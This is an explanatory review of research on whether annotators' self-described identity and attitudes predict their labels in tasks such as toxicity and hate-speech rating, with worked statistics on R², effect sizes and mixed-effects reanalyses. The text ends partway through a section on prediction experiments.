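# How well self-described identity predicts value judgments in annotation tasks

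## What annotators judge and what it means for identity to predict it

Annotators label data with their judgments, which developers use to train or test computer systems. Some of this work is nearly clerical, such as marking which photographs show a bicycle, but much of it requires value judgments about whether a comment is offensive, a chatbot's reply is harmful, or a text treats people fairly. Annotators often disagree on these questions, and many researchers now ask them about traits such as gender, age, ethnicity and religion to see whether these explain the disagreement. How well such traits predict annotators' judgments depends a good deal on how prediction is defined.

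In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) wrote a job advertisement and asked online workers to rate its fairness. In it, a tech company seeks a recent graduate with a "youthful and energetic attitude", native English, impeccable grooming and a willingness to work long hours to support its senior managers. The company especially encourages women to apply, citing the multitasking and organisational skills they often bring, and wants someone ready to share the vision of a "male-dominated executive team". Three workers who described themselves as African-Black and female reacted differently. One thought it was good that the vacancy considered women's input. Another found a "slightly misogynistic vibe" in the reference to the male-dominated team. The third called the vacancy very fair, but on a second look worried that the native-English requirement would exclude fluent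 bilinguals.

Judgments like these affect AI systems through both training and testing. In supervised learning, developers train a model on many human-labelled examples so that it learns to reproduce the labels. Chatbots go through a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, point out that this stage also relies heavily on large amounts of human annotation. Developers then check the finished system against more human labels. If the same sort of people labelled both the training examples and the test, the test will not reveal what those people tend to miss.

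### The basic terms

The advertisement is an *item*, meaning any text, image or AI output that people judge. The person judging it is an *annotator*, or rater. One annotator's judgment of one item is a *label*, which can be a yes, a category or a number from 1 to 5.

*Self-described identity* is what annotators report about their own gender, age, ethnicity, religion, sexuality, class and similar attributes. An *attitude measure* is a question about what they believe or value, such as their political ideology or whether they think hate speech is a problem. Researchers often collect both on one form, and the two are easy to confuse. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, separate them. The distinction matters because if people who worry about online abuse also rate comments as more abusive, that mostly shows that their ratings match their stated attitudes. It doesn't show whether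 women and men rate differently.

*Positionality* is the wider idea that social position and lived experience shape how a person reads and judges. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) defines an annotator's positionality as the way social identity shapes their understanding of the world; Arzberger and colleagues also include cultural norms and personal history. Self-described identity is one rough measure of positionality, because a form can record that an annotator is a 34-year-old woman but won't record experiences such as her ten years of job interviews.

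### Why dataset builders keep individual labels

For a long time, published datasets showed none of this disagreement. Several annotators labelled each item, and the dataset's builders kept only the most common label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes this method, majority voting, as easy to carry out and a strong baseline, but repeats a 2011 warning that it may drown out valid minority voices.

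Suppose ten annotators label a comment about Muslims, and the dataset keeps only the majority label. If all ten call the comment harmless, the dataset records "harmless". If the only two Muslims in the group call it a threat and the other eight call it harmless, the dataset still records "harmless", and nobody who downloads it can tell the two cases apart. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions doesn't help, because the Muslim annotators would still be outvoted.

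Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, think this loss has looked like good practice because "bias" has two meanings. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. A member of the community under discussion may know something the other annotators don't, in which case any prejudice is in the average.

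Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, urge dataset builders to publish more and distinguish four levels of detail. The first and most common is one aggregated label per item. The second gives the split, which is eight to two in the example above. The third lists each annotator's labels under an anonymous code, so a later user can see, for example, that annotator 17 judges everything harshly. The fourth adds what annotators reported about themselves, and only this level lets anyone study identity. Builders have begun to publish more detail, most of all for harmful language.

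Keeping every label doesn't commit anyone to calling every label correct. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement and split each label into parts:

label = true value of the item + difficulty of the item + the annotator's steady tendency + noise of the moment

The steady tendency covers traits such as being consistently harsher than other annotators. The noise covers tiredness, distraction and anything else that would make the same person answer differently tomorrow. *Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same answer when researchers ask the same person again, and low reliability limits how well any variable can predict the answers. This version assumes one true value per item, but Chew and colleagues also offer one for value-laden tasks such as hate speech, in which the true value can differ between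 annotators.

### The argument over social position

Whether the truth of a value judgment differs from person to person is a philosophical dispute before it is a statistical one. Those who take positionality seriously often start from feminist theories of knowledge. Arzberger and colleagues draw on Donna Haraway, who held that knowledge always comes from a particular position, and on Sandra Harding's idea of "strong objectivity". On this view, a judge who states her position is more objective than one who claims to have none, because others can examine what that position led her to notice and overlook. Averaging many labels does not remove the influence of position, since the average leans towards whichever group had the most annotators.

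Another, more practical argument is that some labels require expertise. A hospital would ask doctors rather than passers-by to label its scans, and *Whose Ground Truth?* extends this reasoning by treating lived experience as expertise about certain subjects. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) considers remarks that look like ordinary policy talk to most readers, but that a person from the targeted group would plausibly take to assert or imply something else. That person interprets the remark differently, rather than just reacting more strongly to a meaning everyone shares. The paper describes the *perspectivist* position, as its holders call it, as the view that differing labels on such tasks are legitimate readings from different social locations, and that a model should learn the whole spread of them.

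The sceptical case is mostly that the categories on the form are too coarse. The three women who read the job advertisement ticked the same boxes for ethnicity and gender but had three different concerns. Millions of people share any one of these categories, and they differ in upbringing, work, politics and temperament. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) raises the possibility that individual differences drive variation in perspective more than coarse demographic groupings do. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, mention Venezuelan image labellers who made apparent errors because some Spanish words cover slightly different sets of objects than their English translations. A standard form with boxes for gender, age and ethnicity would not record this difference in language.

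People who believe identity shapes annotators' judgments and people who doubt it can both expect identity questionnaires to predict labels badly. Munir and colleagues complain that researchers usually record identity once, at recruitment, in categories that are too coarse, and that ticking a box does nothing to make annotators draw on the relevant experience when they read an item. Arzberger and colleagues find identity checklists too static, because a person's gender may matter for one text and her ethnicity for the next. Sceptics infer from poor predictions that identity data are not very useful, while believers infer that the questionnaire is a poor measure of something real.

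The believer's inference is reasonable, but if believers blame every weak correlation on the form, no data could ever count against the idea. They therefore need to provide either a better measure that does predict labels, or an experiment in which reminding people of their experience changes how they label.

### What "variance explained" measures

Much of the evidence is reported as R², the *share of variance explained*. Variance measures how spread out the labels are, and is the average of their squared distances from the overall average. Guessing the overall average for every label therefore gives an average squared error equal to the variance. Guessing the women's average for women and the men's average for men makes that error slightly smaller, and R² is the fraction by which it shrinks. R² is 0 if knowing gender doesn't reduce the error at all, and 1 if it allows every label to be predicted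 exactly.

Annotation data complicate this, because a large part of the spread comes from the items. Some comments are vile and some are about gardening. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, define two versions of R² for data with this kind of grouping, and Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, apply both to labels. *Marginal R²* credits only the variables that the researcher named, here identity. *Conditional R²* credits those variables plus the differences between items. Suppose the total variance comes to 100 units, of which identity accounts for 3, differences between items for 45, and everything else for 52. Then

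marginal R² = 3 / 100 = 0.03

conditional R² = (3 + 45) / 100 = 0.48

Anyone who quotes the second number as the influence of identity is wrong by a factor of sixteen.

To capture the differences between items, the regression gives each item its own starting level, called a random intercept. Researchers can do the same for people. An *annotator random intercept* lets each annotator be generally harsher or milder than others, and *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) describes it as a bias term specific to each annotator. (A model with this term counts it in the conditional R² too, so the figure means little until one knows which intercepts went in.)

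Leaving annotator intercepts out of a regression can produce group differences that aren't there. Suppose a dataset includes four non-binary annotators who label fifty comments each, and one of them is unusually lenient. Without the intercepts, the regression treats that person's fifty mild labels as fifty separate pieces of evidence that non-binary people are lenient. With the intercepts, those labels count as evidence of one lenient person, and the claim about the group rests on four people.

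Annotator intercepts also show how much variation identity could have explained. A person's reported gender usually stays the same from one item to the next, so on its own it can account only for steady differences between annotators. Suppose 17 of the 52 leftover units are steady differences of this kind. Adding the 3 units that identity explains gives 20, so identity has explained 15% of what it could on its own. The other 35 leftover units are noise and personal reactions to particular items. Identity can explain any of this only through an interaction with content, for instance if women rated slurs against women more harshly than men did but rated everything else the same.

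### Turning R² into a gap between groups

An R² of 3% sounds tiny, so it helps to convert it into a gap between two groups of people. The gap is usually measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

Take two groups of equal size whose averages lie d apart. Each average is then d/2 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is (d/2)², or d²/4. The variance within each group is 1, because that is the unit. So

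R² = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + 1) = d² / (d² + 4)

and, solving for the gap,

d = 2 × √(R² / (1 − R²))

An R² of 0.03 gives 2 × √(0.03 / 0.97), or about 0.35. If labels on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point within each group, the groups' average labels differ by about a third of a point.

The gap can be converted into a probability. *Not normal*, a comparison of effect sizes, defines the *common language effect size* as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. For bell-shaped data, this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The formula includes √2 because the difference between two independent labels has twice the variance of one label. At d = 0.35, the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

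| R² | Gap in standard deviations (d) | Chance that the member of the higher-rating group rates higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.20 | 56% |
| 3% | 0.35 | 60% |
| 5% | 0.46 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 68% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 92% |

The gap in the last row is about as large as the difference in height between men and women. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary and notes that a treatment that reliably reduced suicide with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

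The conversion assumes groups of equal size, and a small group can differ a lot from the rest while explaining little of the variance. If one group makes up only a tenth of the annotators, an R² of 3% corresponds to a gap of about 0.59. When researchers enter gender, age and ethnicity together, R² measures what they explain jointly, and d is the gap between two equal-sized groups that would explain as much. The denominator of a marginal R² also includes the variance between items, so the 60% describes two people labelling two random items. If they label the same item, the 45 units of item variance in the earlier example drop out, R² rises to 3/55, and the chance rises to about 63%.

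### Three separate questions

*Individual-level prediction* means using identity to predict the label a particular annotator will give. At an R² of 3%, identity barely helps. If we took one annotator from each of two groups and always guessed that the one from the higher-rating group would give the higher rating, we would still be wrong four times in ten.

*Group-level prediction* means using identity to predict the average label of annotators who share an attribute. The same 3% can be enough here because averaging cancels out personal quirks. With a hundred randomly chosen annotators from each group and the same gap of 0.35, the group that tends to rate higher has the higher average more than 99% of the time. Identity data can therefore help a developer learn whether older people as a group find a chatbot's answers ruder, even though it would be nearly useless for guessing one 70-year-old's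 view. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) follows this distinction, using demographic categories to define the label distributions of groups and not as proxies for individual perspectives.

Asking about identity may also alter the labels. *Identity priming* is a change in judgment or behaviour caused by bringing a person's group membership to mind. A *placement effect* is a difference in answers between people asked the identity questions before the main task and people asked them afterwards. Pei and Jurgens put their demographic questions at the end, while Arzberger and colleagues put some at the start because they want annotators to reflect on their identity as they judge. Munir and colleagues hope that prompting people about their experience will change the labels, since they think it brings out readings that would otherwise not surface. For a researcher trying to measure how people would have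 labelled without the prompt, that change is a source of error. If asking first raised every annotator's ratings by the same amount, every average would be wrong but R² would not change. Asking first could also push the groups apart, which would raise R² and make identity look more predictive than it would have been without the questions.

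## Regression studies of how much variation in labels identity explains

Hu and Collier measured how much of the variation in labels identity explains by running the same regression on ten published sets of labels. They predicted each label from what its annotator had reported about themselves, with a random intercept for each text. Most of the annotators were paid workers in the United States reading social media posts. Seven of the sets record only standard demographics, such as gender, age and ethnicity. The other three include attitude measures, and the largest of these, about 106,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, also covers behaviour, such as whether annotators use news sites or online forums.

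| What annotators judged | What they reported | Marginal R² | Share explained within an item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social acceptability (volunteers, 87 countries) | Demographics | 0.5% | 1% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 3% |
| Toxicity (volunteers, 87 countries) | Demographics | 1.7% | 3% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Social bias in posts | Demographics | 3.1% | 11% |
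| Irony (five countries) | Demographics | 9.1% | 11% |
| Social acceptability (mostly US workers) | Demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5% |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 10% |
| Toxicity of Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14% |

The last column excludes the variance between items and is calculated from the marginal and conditional R² that Hu and Collier give for each dataset. Excluding that variance makes the most difference for the social bias labels, where 73% of the variance lies between posts. The 3.1% of the total variance that identity explains there is about a ninth of the variation among people judging the same post.

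Hu and Collier give the range as 1.4% to 10.6% in their text, but their table also lists the 0.5% in the first row. Much background information is missing for the volunteers in that set, so fuller information might have explained more of the variation. Across the seven sets with demographics only, the median is 2.9%, which corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. For comparison, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explain 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in 2012.

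The sets with attitude measures don't have clearly higher R² than the rest, since two of the demographics-only sets exceed 9%. The sets also differ in task, country and sample, so comparing them can't isolate what an attitude question adds. Hu and Collier tested this more directly by removing one variable at a time and recording how far R² fell. For the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments, it fell by 2.4 percentage points without race, 1.9 without LGBTQ status, 1.8 without political affiliation, 1.3 without the annotator's view of whether toxic posts are a problem, and only 0.4 without gender. For irony, removing country of residence lowered R² the most, by 2.7 points. Those annotators lived in Ireland, the UK, the US, India and Australia, so some of the 9.1% explained may reflect local habits of irony rather than values.

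Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline, and it can miss much of identity's effect on ratings. It adds a fixed amount for each trait, regardless of the text or the annotator's other traits. Suppose women rate insults against women half a point higher than men do, and insults against men half a point lower. If the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of insult, the average difference between women and men is zero, and so is the R² for gender, even though gender affects the rating of every comment. The model would also miss an effect of age that raised ratings among conservatives and lowered them among liberals. The text and the annotator's answers together leave between a quarter and 70% of the variance unexplained, and some of that is noise that no questionnaire could predict.

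### The POPQUORN reanalysis

The Reddit comments and emails in the table come from POPQUORN, which Pei and Jurgens collected from annotators matched to the US population by sex, age and race. For the offensiveness ratings, 262 people scored about 50 comments each from 1 to 5, giving 13,036 labels. Their regression included a random intercept for each comment but not for each annotator, and they reported several significant effects of background. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators did, and Hispanic annotators rated them 0.41 points lower than Asian annotators did. Women and men did not differ, but non-binary annotators gave ratings 0.24 points lower than men did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did.

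Maurer and colleagues reproduced this regression and added a random intercept for each annotator. The table shows the estimated gaps in points, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance, and researchers usually call an effect significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero.

| Gap | Comment intercepts only | Comment and annotator intercepts |
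| --- | --- | --- |
| Black vs Asian annotators | 0.183 (0.045) | 0.187 (0.160) |
| Hispanic vs Asian annotators | −0.406 (0.078) | −0.397 (0.279) |
| Non-binary annotators vs men | −0.235 (0.060) | −0.229 (0.215) |
| Women vs men | −0.021 (0.020) | −0.015 (0.072) |

The gaps barely moved, but the standard errors grew about three and a half times and every significant effect disappeared.

When each person gives many labels, leaving out annotator intercepts makes the standard error much too small, because the regression treats each person's leaning as momentary noise. Averaging one person's fifty labels cancels out the noise but not her leaning, which averages out only over more people.

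Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Let m be the number of labels per person, and ρ the share of the leftover variance that consists of steady differences between people. For a trait that stays the same across a person's labels, the true variance of the estimate exceeds the naive one by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In POPQUORN the standard errors grew by a factor of 3.56, so the variance grew by 3.56², or 12.7. With m = 50 labels per annotator, that gives ρ = 11.7 / 49, or about 0.24. Fifty labels from one annotator therefore provide about as much information about a group difference as one label from each of four people (50 / 12.7). If everyone had rated 500 comments instead of 50, the equivalent would still be about four people.

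Identity may still affect the ratings. The best estimate of the gap between Black and Asian annotators is still 0.19 points, but the 95% interval now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which is consistent with both no difference and a difference of half a point on a five-point scale. A study of this design would need about 1,500 annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.19.

Maurer and colleagues reran the analysis only for the offensiveness ratings. Pei and Jurgens also had 506 people rate the politeness of emails and again analyzed the ratings without annotator intercepts, but some of those effects may be more robust. Annotators with a college degree rated the emails 0.145 points less polite than those with a high school education did, with a standard error of 0.015. If that error also grew three and a half times, the effect would remain significant. The higher politeness ratings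 from Black annotators (0.192, standard error 0.032) would no longer be significant under the same increase.

Another POPQUORN result also has to be read with the number of annotators in mind. The dataset's Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier dataset, and Pei and Jurgens found that the average ratings of white annotators correlated with these scores at 0.66, against about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They took this as a sign that white people had produced the earlier scores. But in a sample that mirrors the US population, white annotators supply perhaps six of a comment's nine labels and Black annotators one or two. An average of six labels is less noisy than a single label. Given how weakly these annotators agree with each other, averaging six labels instead of using one would by itself raise a correlation of 0.41 to about 0.64.

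The reanalysis also bears on R². Hu and Collier tried adding an annotator term, found that the estimates hardly changed, and left it out. That is consistent with POPQUORN, where the gaps did not change. But a regression on a limited number of people will always find some pattern by chance. Pei and Jurgens estimated 16 demographic effects from about 246 annotators. Sixteen random variables would explain about 6.5% of the differences between those annotators' averages, or roughly 1.6% of the variance within an item. The real demographics explain about 4%, so perhaps two fifths of that is chance. Chance may also explain why, when Hu and Collier drew 600 instances from the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan data for another experiment, the marginal R² was 20%, nearly double its value in the full dataset.

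### Newer studies of sexism and election posts

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for gender in 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each with six yes-or-no labels for sexism. In a regression without random intercepts, women were slightly but significantly more likely than men to say yes. With random intercepts for tweets and annotators, the difference was no longer significant.

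Some other differences remained. Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist. (Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so this would turn a 50% chance into 32%.) Annotators with only a high school education had 0.63 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree. The largest estimates are harder to interpret. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators, while people living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of people living in Europe. The model multiplies these two estimates, so a Black annotator in Africa has about 0.3 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe. If most of the Black annotators live in Africa, there are very few people from whom to estimate the two effects separately.

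Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that demographics account for 8% of the variance, but their own estimates don't support this. They estimate the variance between tweets at 33.72, between annotators at 5.54 and between languages at 0.30. A logistic regression, the usual kind for yes-or-no labels, adds a fixed 3.29 for noise, which brings the total to 42.85. Tweets, annotators and languages make up 92.3% of that total, and noise makes up the other 7.7%. The 8% is therefore noise, and the total includes no term for demographics. The annotator term, at 13%, is more useful because it measures the steady disagreement that remains among people after the model has allowed for their demographics.

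Researchers still publish tests that ignore repeated labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 34 online workers to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, with three workers per post. The strongest association was between the speculation label and the worker's political ideology, which is an attitude measure, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). For a yes-or-no label, squaring V gives the share of variance explained, so ideology explained about 7% of the variance in speculation labels. For conspiracy labels, V was 0.06, which is less than half a percent of the variance.

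The tests behind these numbers treat about 3,000 judgments as independent, though they came from only 34 people. Three of the 34 were Republicans and one was very conservative. The data on very conservative annotators therefore reflect one person's habits, and having the same people label more posts would not change that. The sample is too small to establish that conservatives use the hate speech label more and the speculation label less, though Wang and colleagues may be right that they do.

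### Which annotators differ on which texts

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues looked for the interactions that simpler regressions leave out. They used four English datasets of harmful language: POPQUORN; the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments; Measuring Hate Speech; and D3CODE, whose annotators live in many countries. They combined up to 19 annotator characteristics with more than 300 measurable features of the texts, such as the number of slurs or long words. Even after they removed some overlapping features, the regressions contained between 455 and 1,652 possible effects.

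With 455 candidate variables, ordinary significance tests at the usual threshold of one in twenty would produce about 23 "significant" effects even if none of the variables had any effect. Maurer and colleagues therefore used a *horseshoe prior*, the starting assumption that nearly all effects are close to zero but a few may be large. It pulls small or uncertain estimates almost to zero and barely changes large, well-supported ones. They counted an effect as surviving if the range containing 90% of its plausible values excluded zero. This filter is strict, so a trait that doesn't survive may still have a modest influence.

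No annotator characteristic remained as an effect on its own in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech. Of the seven effects that remained in POPQUORN, five were features of the text, such as the number of hateful words, and two were interactions between text features and annotator characteristics. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and women and men responded differently to comments that named people.

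In Measuring Hate Speech, 11 of the 15 variables that remained were features of the text, but ideology and age also interacted strongly. Older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives and higher ratings among liberals. A regression with one term for age and one for ideology would average these opposite patterns and could find very little effect of age.

Another interaction in that corpus passed a strict statistical filter but almost certainly reflected which comments annotators happened to label. Hindu annotators appeared to give lower ratings to comments full of slang, misspellings and foreign characters. When Maurer and colleagues looked at the comments, they found that Hindu annotators had by chance received more of this kind and had tended to rate them as not hateful.

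D3CODE has about 32 labels per item, enough to test whether such effects recur. Maurer and colleagues split its annotators at random into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The only annotator characteristic that survived by itself in both halves was *care*, which is an attitude rather than an identity. It is a score from a questionnaire on moral intuitions, and is high for people who think it very important to protect the vulnerable from harm. Identity appeared mostly in combination with the text. For instance, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution, which mostly target women.

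For the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments, Maurer and colleagues analysed three subsets with different annotators and items. Only two annotator variables remained in all three analyses: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether the annotator thought a site should remove it. These item-specific attitudes predict labels well, and Maurer and colleagues see promise in them. But an annotator who wants a comment removed has more or less called it toxic, so these questions nearly repeat the labelling task and explain little about why the annotator chose the label.

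The surviving interactions may also be less certain than they look, for a reason similar to the POPQUORN problem. An annotator intercept doesn't account for differences in how strongly people react to slurs in particular. That would take a random slope, which Maurer and colleagues left out because the computation was infeasible. If some women react strongly to gendered slurs and others hardly at all, the model may again treat one woman's many reactions as independent evidence about women. The split-half test in D3CODE is therefore more persuasive than the survival of any single effect.

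### Texts about a particular group

Two older studies used only texts whose ratings were expected to vary with the annotator's identity. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five posts were anti-Black ("I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"), five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no insult to any group. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings for each kind of post and compared those averages, so each person counted only once in each comparison.

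On the anti-Black posts, Black annotators gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Their ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly. Women rated the posts about a third of a standard deviation higher than men on both questions. Attitudes predicted ratings far better than race or gender did. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist (r = −0.57), as did more conservative annotators (r = −0.44). These correlations correspond to 33% and 19% of the variance between people. Race explained about 1% of the variance in offensiveness ratings, partly because only 13% of the annotators were Black, and gender explained just under 3%.

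These percentages are larger than those of Hu and Collier because averaging over five similar posts removes the differences between items and much of the noise. The racist-beliefs scale also overlaps heavily with the task. It measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and someone who agrees with one post's claim that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal" is unlikely to call that post racist.

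For the posts in African American English, however, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings, although Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate these posts as more toxic. Annotators' racist beliefs correlated with their ratings of racism at only 0.09. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and this time the regression included a random effect for each annotator. Conservative annotators rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The difference was larger for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

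Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than liberals did, but rated African American English as more toxic. In the first study, they also found swearing more offensive. In a dataset that mixed all three kinds of post, these differences could cancel out and leave almost no overall effect of politics. A regression without interactions can't detect this cancelling. The trait here, however, is an attitude rather than an identity.

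Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It contains 50,000 comments and 10,000 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, insulting or violent. *Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. Sachdeva and colleagues used it to separate the hatefulness of a comment from the habits of the person rating it:

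log odds of choosing a rating over the one below it = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − difficulty of that step on the scale

A question about genocide is "difficult" because only extreme comments get a high rating on it. Severity here means reluctance to give high ratings.

They then estimated each annotator's severity twice, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people. The difference shows whether a person sees hate more readily in one kind of comment than in the other. A general habit of giving high ratings affects both estimates, so it cancels out.

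Among the 4,276 Black or white annotators who had rated both comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, the typical Black annotator had 1.42 times the odds of choosing the higher rating when a comment targeted Black people instead of white people. The typical white annotator had 0.97 times the odds. If both had a 50% chance of choosing the higher rating for a comment about white people, their chances for an equally hateful comment about Black people would be 59% for the Black annotator and 49% for the white annotator. The difference between the two groups was significant in a test that counted each annotator once.

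Members of the same group still varied widely. Many Black annotators leaned towards seeing more hate in comments about white people, and most individuals' leanings could not be distinguished from zero. Leanings also differed by ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education. In a further analysis of eight racial groups, Sachdeva and colleagues found that white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group. They didn't find this among Latino annotators, although they had plenty of data on that group.

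The kind of question also mattered. More than 50 people rated a comment that explained why women supposedly don't need to be funny. Women found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups agreed that it was neither violent nor hate speech. A dataset with only a yes-or-no hate speech label would have shown no gender difference for this comment.

These results come from the same corpus in which Maurer and colleagues found no surviving effect of race. The two findings are compatible because Maurer and colleagues measured the wording of comments but did not record which group each comment targeted, so they could not test whether annotators respond differently to attacks on their own group. Sachdeva and colleagues did test this, but their data on targets come from the annotators, who agreed only moderately about whom a comment was aimed at.

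### Labels and causes

These regressions cannot show that identity causes differences in labels, because ethnicity and gender are not randomly assigned. People who differ in one also tend to differ in schooling, religion, politics, where they live and why they took up online work. If Black annotators rate a comment higher, the reason could be their experience of racism or any other characteristic correlated with being Black in that sample.

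Adding more variables to a regression doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of identity's influence. Suppose experience of racism convinces people that hate speech does real damage, and this conviction leads them to give higher ratings. Holding the conviction constant removes part of identity's influence and makes identity look less important than it is. Leaving it out attributes the whole difference in ratings between groups to identity, including any part that comes from something else. Researchers need to know which variables cause which to choose between the two regressions, and they can't learn that from the labels alone.

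For attitudes, even the direction of causation is uncertain. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, annotators answered the attitude questions after rating the posts. Marking several posts as racist may lead someone to express stronger views about racism a few minutes later, which could explain some of the correlation.

A gap in ratings also doesn't show why the groups differ. One group may understand a phrase that the other misses, both may understand it equally well but disagree about how bad it is, or they may agree about how bad it is and differ only in how readily they choose a 5. Sachdeva and colleagues can largely rule out the last explanation by comparing each person's ratings of two kinds of comments. They can't tell whether one group understands the comments better or reacts to them more strongly, and the perspectivist argument that annotators from the targeted group have expertise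 depends on that difference.

A regression on one dataset also can't show whether the identity questions themselves changed the labels. In POPQUORN, for instance, no annotator answered them before the rating task. Comparing it with a dataset that put the questions first wouldn't isolate their effect, because the two would also differ in their items, instructions and annotators. To measure a placement effect, researchers have to give everyone the same task and randomly choose who gets the identity questions first.

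## Experiments that predict labels from identity

In prediction experiments, researchers train a language model on part of a dataset, once with only the texts and once with each annotator's identity added, and compare how well the two versions predict labels held back from training. The R² of the simpler regressions comes partly from chance, but patterns that arose by chance in the training labels shouldn't help the model predict new ones. The regressions also miss any effect of identity that depends on the text, whereas the model can learn that an attribute matters for some texts and not for others.

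### New items and new annotators

Researchers can hold back labels in two ways. They can hold back all the labels for some texts (*unseen items*), while the model trains on other labels from the same people. Or they can hold back all the labels from some people (*unseen annotators*), though the model may still train on other people's labels for the same texts.

Testing a model on new texts but not on new annotators can make identity look more useful than it is. Suppose a dataset has one Pacific Islander man in his late forties, and he rates everything harshly. A model given annotators' profiles will learn to predict harsh ratings for his profile, and it will do well on his ratings of new texts. But because no one else in the dataset shares that profile, the model has learned only how he rates, and the improvement would probably vanish for another man with the same profile.

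A few questions about identity are often enough to single out an annotator, so a model can use the answers to recognise individuals and memorise their labelling habits. POPQUORN records three genders, six ethnic groups, ten age bands and five levels of education, which makes 900 possible profiles for the 262 people who rated offensiveness. Testing on unseen annotators rules out this memorisation, and is also the right test for predicting how people outside the annotator pool would judge something.

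Most of these experiments report *F1*, a score from 0 to 1. For one label, such as "offensive", it combines the share of the model's "offensive" predictions that were right with the share of actual "offensive" labels that the model found. *Macro F1* averages this score over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. F1 can miss a real effect of identity because it ignores changes in probability that don't change the model's best guess. For example, if adding the annotator's identity correctly lowers the probability of "not offensive" from 60% to 52%, the model still predicts "not offensive" and its F1 stays the same.

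### Learning the group or learning the person

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if white annotators are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, a particular white annotator may not. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership helps to predict individual annotators' labels. It used about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, drawn from the dataset of Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments that Hu and Collier later analysed.

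The baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits. A second version added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. Extra layers can improve a model simply by making it larger, so a control version had the same layers but shuffled people among the groups at random. For women's labels, macro F1 was 62.2 (out of 100) without the group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with the shuffled groups. For men's labels, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences was significant for any of the four attributes.

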